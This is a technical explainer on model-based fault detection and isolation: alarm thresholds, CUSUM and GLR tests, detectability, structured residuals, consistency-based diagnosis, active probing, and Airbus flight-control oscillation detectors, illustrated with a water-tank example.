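Umsonst and Sandberg ran this test on a small laboratory plant with two heaters and two temperature sensors, sampled once a second. Their threshold of 5.99 gives P = 0.05, or one false alarm in 20 samples on average. That is 4,320 false alarms a day, which may be tolerable in an experiment but would make the alarm useless to an operator. For one false alarm a day, P has to be 1/86,400, which requires a threshold of 2 ln 86,400, or about 22.7. Since J is a squared length, the residual vector must then reach a length of 4.77, nearly twice the 2.45 needed before.

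The loss of sensitivity is much larger than this suggests. When a fault shifts the pair of residuals by three standard deviations, each sample has a 77% chance of raising the alarm at the lower threshold and a 5% chance at the higher one. If the noise is independent from one sample to the next, the average wait for an alarm grows from just over one second to about twenty.

The false alarm rate is also more sensitive to errors in the noise model when the threshold is high. If the real noise is 10% larger than the engineer's estimate, a threshold of 5.99 gives false alarms in 8.4% of samples instead of 5%, while a threshold of 22.7 gives seven false alarms a day instead of one. Umsonst and Sandberg say that the Gaussian assumption typically fails in reality, and that tuning a threshold for general noise is not trivial. Even the variance can change with how the plant is run. In their experiment,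 one residual had a variance of 0.0555 under one controller and 0.0208 under another.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. In *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems*, Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues consider a plant that switches to a backup whenever the detector raises an alarm. The plant can fail because the detector misses a fault, or because a false alarm switches it to a backup that then breaks down. An unreliable backup is therefore a reason to set the threshold higher. Hu and Seiler describe a related problem in certifying aircraft. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a system with duplicated hardware from the known failure rates of its components, but with analytical redundancy, reliability also depends on how well the detection algorithm performs, and the algorithm adds new ways for the system to fail.

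### Adding up small residuals

The chi-squared test is *stateless*, meaning that it uses only the current residual. A *stateful* test accumulates past residuals, so it can detect a small fault that lasts. The best known is the *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954. Its recursion is

g(k) = max(0, g(k−1) + s(k)), with g(0) = 0 and an alarm if g(k) > h.

Here s(k) is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the current residual is after the fault than before it. For a single residual with unit variance and a fault that raises its mean from 0 to δ,

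s(k) = δ (r(k) − δ/2).

On average, s is negative before the fault and positive after it. The max keeps g from falling below zero, so g does not have to climb back from a large negative value when a fault follows a long healthy period. To detect shifts in both directions, the engineer runs a second CUSUM on −r.

If δ = 1 and the residuals are 0.3, 1.8, 0.9, −0.2, 1.6 and 2.1, subtracting 0.5 from each and applying the recursion gives g = 0, 1.3, 1.7, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.7. No single residual is remarkable, but evidence of a shift is accumulating.

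In *The CUSUM algorithm*, Granjon (2014) simulated unit-variance noise whose mean rose from 0 to 1 at sample 1,000. A threshold on the raw signal could not reliably detect the change. A CUSUM with a threshold of h = 100 raised the alarm at sample 1,201 and estimated that the change occurred at sample 1,001. When the algorithm also had to estimate the original mean and the variance from the data, it raised the alarm at sample 1,278.

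That threshold is much higher than most uses require. Setting h to ln 86,400, or about 11.4, is enough to keep false alarms to at most one in 86,400 samples. When false alarms are rare, Granjon approximates the detection delay as ln γ divided by the average of s after the change, where γ is the required number of samples between false alarms. With unit variance and a shift of δ, the average of s is δ²/2, so a fault half as large takes four times as long to detect, even with a test designed for it.

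The table compares this CUSUM, designed for δ = 1, with a test that raises an alarm whenever a residual exceeds a fixed threshold of 4.23. That threshold also gives one false alarm in 86,400 samples. Both tests detect only increases, and shifts are in standard deviations.

| Lasting shift in the residual | Average wait, single-sample test | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 samples | 23 samples |
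| 2 | 78 samples | 8 samples |
| 4 | 2 samples | 4 samples |
| 6 | 1 sample | 3 samples |

The single-sample test is quicker for large, abrupt faults, and the CUSUM is far quicker for small, persistent ones. This matters for the gauge. If it suddenly reads 5 cm too high, the tank's residual is 5 cm for one minute, more than seven standard deviations, and 0.5 cm from then on. A single-sample test has one good chance to catch this. If the bias instead creeps up over an hour, no residual is ever that large, and a stateful test is much more likely to find the fault. (The figures in the table assume that the noise in successive residuals is independent. This holds for the innovations of a well-tuned Kalman filter, but not for the tank's parity residual.)

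According to Granjon's review, later work proved that, for a given limit on false alarms, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case detection delay, but only for the shift the CUSUM was designed to detect. Granjon recommends designing for the most likely shift, or for the smallest one if several sizes are possible. If the real shift is less than half the design value, g no longer rises on average, and an alarm occurs only if noise happens to push g over the threshold.

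The *generalised likelihood ratio test*, or GLR, avoids having to choose δ. At each time k it tries every possible starting time j and, for each, the shift that best fits the residuals since then. With unit variance, the best-fitting shift is their average, and the test becomes

g(k) = max over j of [r(j) + … + r(k)]² / (2(k − j + 1)), with an alarm if g(k) > h.

For the six residuals above, the maximum is 3.84, for a shift of 1.24 starting at the second residual. If j = k, the expression is half the square of the latest residual, so the GLR includes a single-sample test as a special case. The GLR therefore reacts quickly to faults of almost any size. But searching over so many possibilities also makes noise more likely to look like a fault, so the threshold must be higher. As a result, a CUSUM designed for the exact shift that occurs is usually a little faster. Granjon objects that the computation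 grows with the length of the record, which rules out the full GLR for continuous monitoring. Engineers can limit the computation by considering only recent starting times, but they may then miss faults too small to detect without a longer record.

Umsonst and Sandberg's stateful test uses a moving average that gives each new residual a weight of 0.2 and the previous average a weight of 0.8. Once the average settles after a lasting shift, the shift is three times as large relative to the noise as it is in a single residual. This test doesn't require a fault size to be specified either, but the choice of weight makes it more sensitive to some faults than others, as the choice of δ does for the CUSUM.

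### Designing for an imperfect model

All these tests use the residual as it is, whereas *robust* design tries to improve it. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1983) describe the aim in *Failure Detection with Uncertain Models* as generating signals that are as sensitive as possible to failures and as insensitive as possible to model errors.

One way to make a residual less sensitive to model errors is to use less of the model. Frisk (2001), in *Residual Generation for Fault Diagnosis*, considers a plant with two consecutive stages and a sensor after each. To check the last sensor, an engineer can predict its reading from the plant's input, which requires an accurate parameter for each stage, or from the middle sensor, which requires only the second stage's parameter. Both residuals respond identically to a fault in the last sensor. But the second cannot reveal a fault in the first stage, and it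 is also affected by the middle sensor's noise and faults. For a jet-engine model with more than twenty states, Frisk found a fourth-order relation that gave a residual with the specified fault sensitivity. He cautions that a lower order does not always mean less dependence on the model.

Another of Frisk's examples shows how an engineer's demands can make a residual less robust. An unknown disturbance affects two sensors, the second about twice as strongly as the first, but each of these gains is uncertain by up to 0.5. A fault in the first sensor has a gain of 3, and a fault in the second has a gain of 4. Frisk first asked for a residual that responds equally to the two faults, and the optimised design let the disturbance through with a worst-case gain of 1.683. Cancelling the disturbance in the nominal model requires subtracting half the second reading from the first, which makes the fault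 responses 3 and −2. When Frisk asked for responses in that ratio instead, the worst-case gain fell to 0.79 for a filter of the same overall size, but the residual responded less strongly to the second fault than to the first.

The method from Sheikhi and colleagues' survey weights the model's relations using fault-free data. It works similarly, but measures the mismatch between the model and the real system instead of assuming bounds on it. The weighting makes the residual smaller when there is no fault, so the engineer can set a lower alarm threshold. With recordings from several experiments, the engineer can minimise either the average mismatch or the worst.

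The residual that varies least in healthy operation may not respond to the fault that matters. Suppose two tanks in a row each have a gauge. In healthy recordings, a sluggish inlet valve makes the first tank's residual vary by 0.5 cm and the second's by only 0.1 cm. Weighting the two residuals to minimise this variation puts most of the weight on the second, which does not respond to a leak in the first tank. The survey's basic formulation does not prevent this, because its constraint requires a minimum response to at least one fault, not every fault. An engineer who needs to detect leaks in both tanks could design a separate residual for each leak.

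Instead of changing the residual, the engineer can change the threshold over time. Model errors often grow with activity, so an *adaptive threshold* rises when the input does. Suppose the tank's valve may deliver up to 10% more or less than the commanded change, and the noise calls for a margin of 2 cm. The threshold can then be

J_th(k) = 2 + 0.1|u(k)|.

If the largest command is 30 cm a minute, a fixed threshold would have to be 5 cm, so a leak of 3 cm a minute would rarely raise an alarm. The adaptive threshold is 2 cm while the inflow is steady, which is low enough to detect that leak. But during the largest command, even a leak of 4 cm a minute would probably go undetected. A valve that always delivers 8% less than commanded would go undetected at any command, apart from chance alarms, because the threshold rises faster with the command than the fault's effect does.

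The same idea works for observers. Rostampour (2016), in *FDT for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, writes the next residual as λr(k) + δ(k) plus the effect of any fault, where λ is the fraction of the old residual that remains and δ(k) is the total uncertainty. If the engineer can find a bound δ̄(k) on the uncertainty, the threshold

r̄(k+1) = |λ| r̄(k) + δ̄(k)

rules out false alarms, provided it starts above the residual. It is a cautious threshold, since it assumes that the errors always add up in the worst possible way, so a moderate fault can stay below it indefinitely.

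### A detector of model error?

A residual compares the plant with the model, so a large residual could mean that the plant is faulty or that the model is inaccurate. If the model is poor enough, the fault detector is in effect detecting model error. Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock (1988), in *Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection*, say that model uncertainty affects the performance of all failure detection algorithms.

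A more sensitive test can make this problem worse. The limescale in the outlet pipe shifts the tank's residual by 0.5 cm, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. A single-sample test with a threshold set for rare false alarms would seldom detect this shift. But a CUSUM, which accumulates deviations over time, would raise an alarm in about 45 minutes if it were designed for a shift of one standard deviation. It would do the same if the valve were letting in 0.5 cm a minute too much. Accumulating deviations gives stronger evidence that the plant and the model disagree, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a fault in the plant or an error in the model.

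One of several replies from engineers is that the model only has to be accurate in the relation that the residual checks. Frisk's shorter relation, for example, works no matter how badly the engineer has modelled the first stage. Small models are often good enough to detect changes, even when a full physical model would be very complicated.

Another reply is to measure the model error and allow for it. Emami-Naeini and colleagues use knowledge of the error to derive an inequality, the *threshold selector*, whose solution is the set of sensor failures that a detector can find despite the error. Failures outside this set are too small to detect. Sheikhi and colleagues note that statistical guarantees are also possible for mismatches that the recordings do not contain, but that performance depends on how well the data represent the mismatch. Recordings made within 10 cm of the tank's normal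 level would reveal little about how the outflow behaves 50 cm higher, so a threshold based on them could produce false alarms as soon as an operator raised the level that far.

A third option is to look for changes in the residual instead of expecting it to be zero. Granjon's CUSUM with an estimated mean does this, so a constant model error becomes part of the baseline. The method doesn't help with errors that vary with the level or the inflow. It also makes slow faults harder to detect, because an estimate that keeps updating could absorb a leak that grows over several months, along with the wear.

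These replies seem adequate when the engineer knows roughly how large the model error can get and the important faults are larger than that. They are much weaker when the plant operates under conditions nobody has recorded, because the engineer can then only guess the size of the error. An alarm caused by model error can still be useful, though. If limescale has narrowed the outlet, the operator may want to know, whether the engineer calls it wear or a fault.

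## Which faults can be detected and told apart?

The threshold determines how large a fault must be to raise an alarm. But some faults raise no alarm at any size, because they change the measurements only in ways that a healthy plant or an ordinary disturbance also could. Others raise an alarm without revealing which part is broken. Engineers can work out from the model which faults fall into each group before they build the detector.

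### The detectability condition

Sheikhi and colleagues call a fault *detectable* if it takes the recorded inputs and outputs out of the healthy behaviour set. To check this, they sort the signals by what the detector knows about them and write the noise-free plant as

H(q)ξ + L(q)z + F(q)f = 0.

The vector z holds the known signals, which are the inputs and measurements. The vector ξ holds the unknown signals that are not faults, namely the state and the disturbances, and f is the fault. The symbol q means "one time step later", so qx(k) is x(k+1). The fault is detectable if and only if

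rank [H(q) F(q)] > rank H(q).

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent columns it has, and each column of H shows how one unknown signal enters the equations. If the fault's column is independent of these, some combination of the equations removes ξ but keeps f, and that combination gives a residual. If the rank stays the same, a suitable state and disturbance could account for everything the fault does. (Because the entries contain q, the rank can drop at particular values of q. The test uses the highest rank.)

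For the tank, the two equations are

(0.9 − q)x + u + fₐ + d = 0,  x − y + fₛ = 0.

If a lid keeps out the rain, the level x is the only unknown, and H is the single column (0.9 − q, 1). The valve fault has the column (1, 0) and the gauge fault has (0, 1). Adding either column to H raises its rank from 1 to 2, so both faults are detectable. Without the lid, the rain adds the column (1, 0) to H and raises its rank to 2. H has only two rows, so a fault column cannot raise the rank further, and neither fault is detectable.

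A second level gauge adds a third equation. The engineer can then detect gauge faults even when it rains, because the two gauges should agree. Adding more level gauges never makes the valve fault detectable, because its column is identical to the rain's. Detecting it requires a different kind of measurement, such as a flow meter on the inlet pipe.

### Faults that leave no trace

A fault can pass the rank test and still go undetected if it changes over time in a particular way. In the covered tank, a gauge error contributes fₛ(k+1) − 0.9fₛ(k) to the residual. This is zero if the error shrinks by a tenth every minute, say from 5 cm to 4.5 and then 4.05. A healthy tank with an extra 5 cm of water would produce the same readings as it drained. The error is detectable only in the first minute, when the reading makes an unexplained jump of 5 cm. Someone who wanted to hide a manipulation could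 look for such signals.

Nyberg and Frisk (2020), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, call a fault *weakly detectable* if it is detectable but its effect on every residual fades when the fault is constant. Faults in Chen's pendulum sensor and in the gauge on a tank without an outlet are examples. To find such faults in advance, the engineer evaluates the fault's effect on the residuals at q = 1, which corresponds to a constant signal. The factor q − 0.9 then becomes 0.1 for the tank with an outlet, and q − 1 becomes zero for the tank without one.

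Other faults can be detected only in part of the operating range. Nyberg and Frisk describe a car engine in which a residual compares the measured airflow with the flow predicted from the throttle angle and the pressure in the intake manifold. When that pressure is below 53 kPa, air passes the throttle so fast that the flow no longer depends on the pressure. A faulty pressure sensor then leaves the residual at zero if its wrong readings are also below 53 kPa.

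Feedback control can hide faults too. Suppose the tank's gauge freezes at exactly 100 cm, the level that the controller is supposed to maintain. The controller then leaves the inflow alone. The model predicts a constant reading when the inflow is constant, so the residual is zero. If the tank then springs a leak of 5 cm a minute, the water eventually settles at half its normal depth, and the residual is still zero. In the earlier example of a frozen gauge, an operator's command to shut the inlet revealed the fault, but here nobody gives such a command.

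With a working gauge, the controller's higher command would reveal the leak, as it did for the cracked tank. A separate check on the variance might also detect a frozen gauge, because its readings lose their noise. If the gauge froze slightly off target, many controllers would keep adjusting the inflow to correct the difference, which would make the residual grow.

### Two gauges and three residuals

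To isolate a fault, an engineer needs residuals that respond differently to different faults. Suppose the covered tank has two gauges, with readings y₁ and y₂. Then there are three natural comparisons:

r₁ = y₁(k) − y₂(k),
r₂ = y₁(k+1) − 0.9y₁(k) − u(k),
r₃ = y₂(k+1) − 0.9y₂(k) − u(k).

The residual r₁ compares the gauges with each other, while r₂ and r₃ compare the model with gauge 1 and gauge 2, respectively. A valve fault therefore does not affect r₁, a fault in gauge 2 does not affect r₂, and a fault in gauge 1 does not affect r₃. In the table, 1 means the residual responds to the fault and 0 means it does not.

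| Fault | r₁: gauge 1 against gauge 2 | r₂: model against gauge 1 | r₃: model against gauge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gauge 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inlet valve | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both gauges, by the same amount | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first three patterns, 110, 101 and 011, are all different, so an engineer who sees one of them can look up which component is at fault. This is the method of *structured residuals*. Without the second gauge, only r₂ is left, and it responds to both valve faults and gauge faults, so the detector can still raise an alarm but can no longer isolate the fault.

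The last row shows a more serious problem. If somebody has calibrated both gauges against the same wrong mark, their readings match each other but not the model. The pattern is 011, and an engineer using the table would replace a working valve. The size of the residuals doesn't help either. When both gauges start to read 5 cm too high, r₂ and r₃ are 5 cm for a minute and 0.5 cm after that. A valve that let in an extra 5 cm in one minute and an extra 0.5 cm a minute from then on would give identical residuals. To choose between these explanations, the engineer needs other information, for example that this valve never fails in that way.

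Nyberg and Frisk point out that tables like this usually depend on the assumption that two faults cannot compensate for each other. Under that assumption, faults in both gauges would give the pattern 111. Equal biases violate it because they cancel in r₁.

The rank test can also show whether faults can be isolated, or told apart. Sheikhi and colleagues treat the faults that a residual should ignore as extra disturbances and move their columns into H. With two gauges, the tank has three equations and one unknown state. Moving one fault into H raises its rank to 2, and another fault can still raise it to 3. Moving two faults into H raises its rank to 3, the maximum for three equations, so the remaining fault cannot raise it further. The tank's faults can therefore be told apart if they occur one at a time, but not if any combination may occur.

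### Directions and banks of observers

Beard's detection filter tells faults apart by the direction of the residual vector. If r₂ and r₃ are the coordinates of a point, a fault in gauge 1 moves the point along the direction (1, 0), a fault in gauge 2 along (0, 1), and a valve fault along (1, 1). With noise, the point rarely lies on one of these lines, so the engineer picks the fault whose direction is closest. The point (4.5, 1) is 13 degrees from gauge 1's direction and 32 degrees from the valve's, which suggests a fault in gauge 1.

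Simultaneous faults are harder to handle this way, as Sheikhi and colleagues note. Suppose gauge 1 reads 5 cm too high and gauge 2 reads 2.5 cm too high. The point (5, 2.5) is closest to the valve's direction, even though the valve is fine. The pattern of the three residuals would be 111, which at least rules out any single fault in the table. Frisk observed in 2001 that structured residuals were common but fixed directions had seen little use, probably because such residual vectors are hard to design.

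A *bank of observers* runs several observers in parallel, each designed to be insensitive to a different set of faults. The simplest way to make an observer insensitive to a sensor's faults is to leave that sensor disconnected. For example, an observer that receives only y₁ and the valve command cannot respond to a fault in gauge 2, and its residual is a filtered version of r₂. For other faults, the engineer can use an unknown-input observer, which cancels the effect of a fault the same way it cancels the effect of rain.

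The most powerful bank has one residual for each fault, and each residual responds only to its own fault. This bank can isolate any combination of faults, but it needs at least as many sensors as faults. The tank has three possible faults and only two gauges, so the engineer must use residuals that each respond to two faults. According to Frisk, residuals that ignore more faults also tend to be more complex and to depend more on the model.

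Making a residual unaffected by one fault can also make another fault harder to detect. Nyberg and Frisk designed a residual that is unaffected by elevator faults for a linear model of an aircraft with three sensors and three actuators. The altitude then enters the residual only through its rate of change. If the altitude sensor develops a constant error, the residual responds at first and then returns to zero. They note that no other design could avoid this.

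### What a silent residual means

Noisy measurements require an alarm threshold, and a residual marked 1 in the table may not stay above it. Suppose the threshold for each residual is 2 cm, about three standard deviations of the noise. When gauge 1 starts to read 5 cm too high, r₁ and r₂ both exceed the threshold in the first minute, which gives the correct pattern, 110. From the second minute on, r₁ is still 5 cm but r₂ is 0.5 cm, so the pattern becomes 100, which is not in the table.

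Nyberg and Frisk therefore replace most of the 1s with Xs, which mean that the residual may respond to the fault but doesn't have to. An alarm from r₁ still implies that one of the gauges is faulty, but the lack of an alarm from r₂ no longer rules out any fault. The pattern 100 then leaves two candidates, gauge 1 and gauge 2, which is less precise than the original table but correct.

The 1s assume that a faulty component always behaves in a visibly wrong way. This assumption is called *exoneration*, because it lets engineers clear a component when a residual that should respond to its faults does not. Whether it is reasonable depends on how the component can fail. Nyberg and Frisk use the example of an inverter, a circuit that outputs 1 when its input is 0 and 0 when its input is 1. If the inverter can only fail by getting stuck at 0, a single correct output of 1 proves that it works, but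 if a broken inverter produces random outputs, a correct output could be due to chance.

### How much to assume about a fault

More generally, the more a model restricts how a fault can behave, the easier the fault is to isolate. In one of Nyberg and Frisk's examples, the effects of two actuators add up to a single measured output. Suppose two pumps feed one pipe, and a meter measures the total flow. At commands of 10 and 10 the meter reads 18, and at commands of 10 and 20 it reads 28. If a faulty pump always delivers the same fraction of its command, the first pump must be running at 80%, because a fault in the second pump alone would require it to run at 80% in one case and 90% in the other. But if the fraction can vary freely over time, a fault in the second pump can explain these readings too, as it could any other readings.

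This can make isolation one-sided. Nyberg and Frisk call one fault isolable from another if it can produce an observation that the other cannot. In the tank with one gauge, a leak lowers the readings by 5, 9.5 and 13.6 cm, but a gauge error that grew in the same way would produce the same readings. If gauge errors may take any form, it is impossible to prove from the readings that the tank is leaking. But a leak cannot cause a sudden upward jump, so some gauge faults can be distinguished from a leak.

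A restrictive fault model separates more faults but requires knowing how things break. Nyberg and Frisk warn that this knowledge can be extremely difficult to get, since recordings of faulty operation are rare, especially early in a system's development. A restrictive model can also be wrong. If the first pump's output actually fluctuates, the test above might rule out that pump and attribute the fault to the second.

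### Diagnosis without a list of faults

Researchers in artificial intelligence developed *consistency-based diagnosis*, which needs no fault models. They describe only how each component behaves when it works, and infer which components would have to be broken for the observations to make sense. Nyberg and Frisk trace the method's best-known algorithms to Reiter and to de Kleer and Williams, who published them in 1987.

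The method starts from *conflicts*, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, given the model and the observations. A *diagnosis* is a set of broken components that includes at least one from every conflict, and it is *minimal* if no smaller subset of it is also a diagnosis. If a broken component can behave in any way, adding components to a diagnosis always gives another diagnosis, so the minimal diagnoses determine all the others.

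Control engineers' residuals fit directly into this scheme. Each residual relies on certain components to work, and when it raises an alarm, those components form a conflict. An alarm from r₁ means that gauge 1 and gauge 2 cannot both be working. An alarm from r₂ means the same for the valve and gauge 1. For the pattern 110, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the diagnosis that nothing is broken.
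2. The conflict from r₁ rules this out. Replace it with two diagnoses, gauge 1 and gauge 2.
3. The conflict from r₂ contains gauge 1, so that diagnosis survives. Gauge 2 alone does not resolve this conflict, so extend it to gauge 2 and the valve, and to gauge 2 and gauge 1.
4. Drop the pair of gauges, because gauge 1 alone is enough.

The table gives the result for each pattern of alarms.

| Alarms (r₁, r₂, r₃) | Minimal diagnoses |
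|---|---|
| 100 | gauge 1; or gauge 2 |
| 110 | gauge 1; or gauge 2 and the valve |
| 101 | gauge 2; or gauge 1 and the valve |
| 011 | the valve; or both gauges |
| 111 | any two of the three |

For the pattern 011, this method lists the two miscalibrated gauges as a possible explanation, as well as the valve. The table of fault patterns led to the wrong answer because it took the fact that r₁ did not fire as proof that both gauges worked. Consistency-based diagnosis in this form never makes that inference for any component. An engineer might still check the valve first, since one fault is often more likely than two. But a shared calibration mistake is one event, even though it counts as two faults.

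The method makes no assumptions about how components break, so it can handle a fault that nobody listed. Suppose a technician replaces gauge 2 with one that reads in inches. A table of faults probably wouldn't include this, but r₁ and r₃ raise alarms, and gauge 2 is the only single component that resolves both conflicts.

The method can fail in at least three ways, though. One is that the fault may lie outside the list of components. If the tank leaks, r₂ and r₃ respond, and the minimal diagnoses are either the valve or both gauges. The tank is missing because the engineer didn't list it as a component that could break. Once it is added, the minimal diagnoses are the valve, the tank or both gauges. So the engineer has to foresee where a fault could occur, though not what the fault will be.

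The method may also accept physically impossible explanations. Nyberg and Frisk describe a lamp that is lit although its switch is off. A switch stuck closed explains this. Without fault models, the method also accepts a stuck switch together with a broken lamp, even though a broken lamp gives no light. To exclude such cases, the engineer can model the known faults and add an "unknown" mode for the rest. But the unknown mode is compatible with any behaviour of the component, so observations can never rule it out. Many explanations can also remain. In a standard example with five components, two conflicts leave four minimal diagnoses, which stand for 27 of the 32 possible combinations of working and broken parts.

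Finally, the logic treats every alarm as certain. If gauge 1 is faulty and model error causes a false alarm in r₃, the pattern changes from 110 to 111. The diagnosis is then that at least two components are broken.

Christiano's proposal for neural networks mainly requires detecting when the normal reasons cannot account for an output, which is the equivalent of a conflict. It doesn't require identifying the part responsible. However, the vault's owner would still want to know whether an unusual mechanism means a robbery or something harmless, and telling these apart is a problem of isolation.

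### Locating unforeseen faults with learned residuals

In *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, Jung (2019) tested whether this kind of reasoning still works without accurate equations, using a simulation of two connected tanks with sensors for both levels and both outflows. Jung assumed that the engineer knows only which quantities affect which others, for example that a tank's outflow depends on its level. Seven small neural networks learned the unknown functions from fault-free data, each using only the variables that a particular group of equations allowed. A deviating residual would therefore point to its own group of equations.

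Jung then simulated a leak in the first tank, a fault that appeared nowhere in the training data. Two of the seven residuals deviated clearly. Their groups had two equations in common, one for the water balance of the first tank and one for its outflow sensor. A leak affects the water balance, so the method had narrowed the fault to two candidates, one of them correct. A third residual should also have deviated, which would have singled out the water balance. Jung suggests that the network for this residual may not have been accurate enough.

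This missing response shows the danger of exoneration, which means treating an equation as fault-free because a residual that uses it did not respond. The third residual, which relied on the water balance, did not respond, and neither did two others that relied on the outflow sensor. Exoneration would therefore have ruled out both candidates and left no explanation.

In the other scenario, a clogged outlet on the second tank, the deviating residuals again narrowed the fault to two equations, including the correct one. Another residual jumped when the clogging began but soon returned to normal, and an alarm during that jump would have identified the fault uniquely. This is encouraging for learned models, but it is only a simulation with two faults, and Jung compared the residuals before and after each fault without running an automatic alarm. The localisation also depended on the physical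 structure that Jung built into the networks. A single network trained on all the signals at once might have detected the leak, but its error would not have shown which equation the leak affected.

### Choosing inputs that separate faults

All the methods so far are *passive*, meaning they only observe the plant. In *active diagnosis*, the engineer also chooses inputs that make faults easier to detect or tell apart. Sheikhi and colleagues consider this most useful when the fault is small compared with the noise or looks much like an ordinary disturbance.

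Suppose r₂ and r₃ in the controlled tank both settle at 5 cm. Either the valve is letting in 5 cm a minute too much, or the outlet is half blocked and holds back 5 + 0.05x cm a minute, where x is the height above the normal level in cm. At the normal level, x is zero and the two faults are indistinguishable. If the engineer has the controller raise the level by 10 cm, the residuals stay at 5 cm for the valve fault and rise to 5.5 cm for the blockage. With gauge noise of 0.5 cm, averaging either residual over four minutes reduces its noise to about 0.17 cm, so the difference is three standard deviations. Raising the level by 20 cm would double the difference but also take the tank to its upper alarm limit.

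A similar test reveals the gauge that froze at exactly 100 cm. When the engineer asks for 105 cm, the controller increases the inflow, but the reading stays at 100 cm. In the example of the two pumps, the engineer only needs to vary the ratio between the commands.

For larger plants, the engineer starts with one model of the healthy plant and one for each possible fault. The engineer can then look for a sequence of inputs for which the models' possible outputs do not overlap, so that the measurements rule out all but one model. If the uncertainties are random, the engineer instead looks for inputs that push the predicted output distributions apart. Sheikhi and colleagues report that exact solutions exist only for a few simple cases, such as a linear plant with one input, one output and two candidate models. The other cases lead to nonconvex optimisation problems, in which a search can get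 stuck at a solution that is far from the best. Methods based on sets of possible outputs require especially heavy computation, although researchers have moved some of it offline.

Probing also takes the process away from its target, wears out valves, and strains equipment that may already be damaged. It can make the residual less reliable, because the model may be less accurate at the new operating point. Frisk argues that engineers should be able to detect faults during normal operation, without special tests. Feedback from a faulty sensor can quickly make a control loop unstable, so there may be time for only a few samples. Active diagnosis therefore seems better suited to scheduled checks, or to narrowing the candidate faults after a passive detector has raised an alarm.

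Some faults cannot be told apart by changing the inputs. In a linear plant, probing does not change what an additive fault contributes to the residual. The two equally biased gauges would therefore look like a faulty valve under any sequence of commands, and the engineer would have to measure the inflow or put a dipstick in the tank to tell the difference. Probing does help with the blocked outlet, the frozen gauge and the weak pump, because their effects depend on the level or the command.

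## How well has the method worked in practice?

Airbus has used model-based detection since the A380 to look for one specific fault in its airliners' flight controls. Results for cars, trucks and factory machines often come from research tests, which can show that a detector finds a fault but reveal little about how often it would raise false alarms over years of use.

### Oscillating control surfaces on the Airbus A380

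In a modern airliner, a computer sends commands to the actuators that move the rudder, elevators and ailerons. If an electronic component in this chain fails or a mechanical part breaks, a spurious sine wave can enter the signal and make the control surface oscillate. The sine wave may add to the normal signal or replace it. Airbus calls either fault an *oscillatory failure case*.

*A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System* (Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret, 2016) explains that detecting oscillations in a control surface can save weight. These oscillations put extra load on the aircraft. If the computer can't detect an oscillation of a given size, engineers must design the structure to withstand it, which can require reinforcement. The detector therefore has to find every oscillation above a certain amplitude within a fixed number of cycles. Three cycles take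 0.6 seconds at 5 Hz and six seconds at 0.5 Hz.

Before the A380, Airbus detected these failures with basic signal processing and no model. According to Goupil and colleagues, this gave complete coverage without false alarms, but it couldn't meet the A380's stricter load requirements or handle its new actuators. In the lecture slides *Fault Detection and Isolation*, Farges adds that the A380's oscillations can fall within the frequency range that the flight computer uses. The computer may move the elevator back and forth to counter turbulence, and that movement alone would look much like a fault. A model that receives the same command can account for it.

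The A380's model describes a single hydraulic actuator. It predicts how fast the actuator's rod moves:

dy/dt = V₀ √[(ΔP − (F_air + F_damp)/S) / ΔP_ref].

Here y is the rod's position, and V₀ is the speed the computer requests, based on how far y is from the commanded position. ΔP is the hydraulic pressure, ΔP_ref is the pressure at which an unloaded rod reaches its maximum speed, and S is the area of the piston. F_air is the force of the air on the control surface, and F_damp is the resistance of a standby actuator attached to the same surface. The detector uses this equation to predict the position, then subtracts the prediction from the measured position to get the residual.

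To save computing time, Airbus fixed the pressure and the damping coefficient at their most probable values and set the aerodynamic force to zero. These are large simplifications. For example, if the aerodynamic force cancels a fifth of the pressure and nothing else slows the rod, the rod moves at √0.8, or 89%, of the predicted speed. The predicted position is then ahead of the actual position while the surface moves, but the two match again once the surface reaches the commanded position.

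The model receives the command but not the measured position, so it works like the tank simulation with a gain of zero. This is acceptable because the real and simulated actuators both move towards the commanded position, so any starting error decays. Leaving out the measured position also keeps a faulty oscillation out of the prediction.

The computer splits the residual into frequency bands and counts how often it crosses a threshold on alternate sides of zero. After enough crossings, it declares a failure and switches to the standby actuator. A large error in one direction counts as a single crossing, and the count falls after a while, so the detector tolerates a crude model. In one recorded flight without a fault, an elevator's residual reached about 1° during strong manoeuvres. However, the test detects only oscillations. Airbus treats a jammed surface, or one that runs to its stop,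 as a separate kind of failure.

Airbus tested the detector on simulators and during several hundred hours of flight on four A380s. Goupil and colleagues report that the certified system covers all oscillatory failures with very good robustness in service. This is strong evidence that a simplified model can work in a safety-critical product. However, Goupil and colleagues also call the fault very rare, so the claim of full coverage probably rests mostly on simulated failures. They don't give a count of real failures or false alarms in service, and the test flights alone were too short to establish a very low false-alarm rate. Even 300 hours without a false alarm would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per 100 hours.

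### A better model that hid part of the fault

The A350 had stricter load requirements, so Airbus needed to detect smaller oscillations. The A350's detector uses a modified *extended Kalman filter*, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear models, to estimate some of the actuator's physical parameters in flight. The model can then adapt when, for example, the force of the air on the control surface changes.

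An early test of this kind of estimation used about 23 minutes of recorded data from an A380 elevator. Estimating the aerodynamic force and the damping coefficient cut the average size of the residual from 0.032° to 0.013°. With a threshold of 0.25° and three cycles required for an alarm, the simpler A380 model produced several false alarms and the adaptive model produced none.

The engineers then added a simulated oscillation of 0.4° at 5 Hz to the recording. The simpler version detected it after 0.719 seconds and the adaptive one after 0.703 seconds. But the adaptive model made the oscillation smaller in the residual, and with the threshold at 0.25° it could not have detected an oscillation smaller than 0.4°. The estimator uses the measured position, so it can adjust the actuator's estimated parameters to fit part of the fault. The tank's observer had a similar problem, because a higher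 gain removed more of the fault from the residual. Reducing the residual when there is no fault is therefore an improvement only if the fault's effect on the residual shrinks by less.

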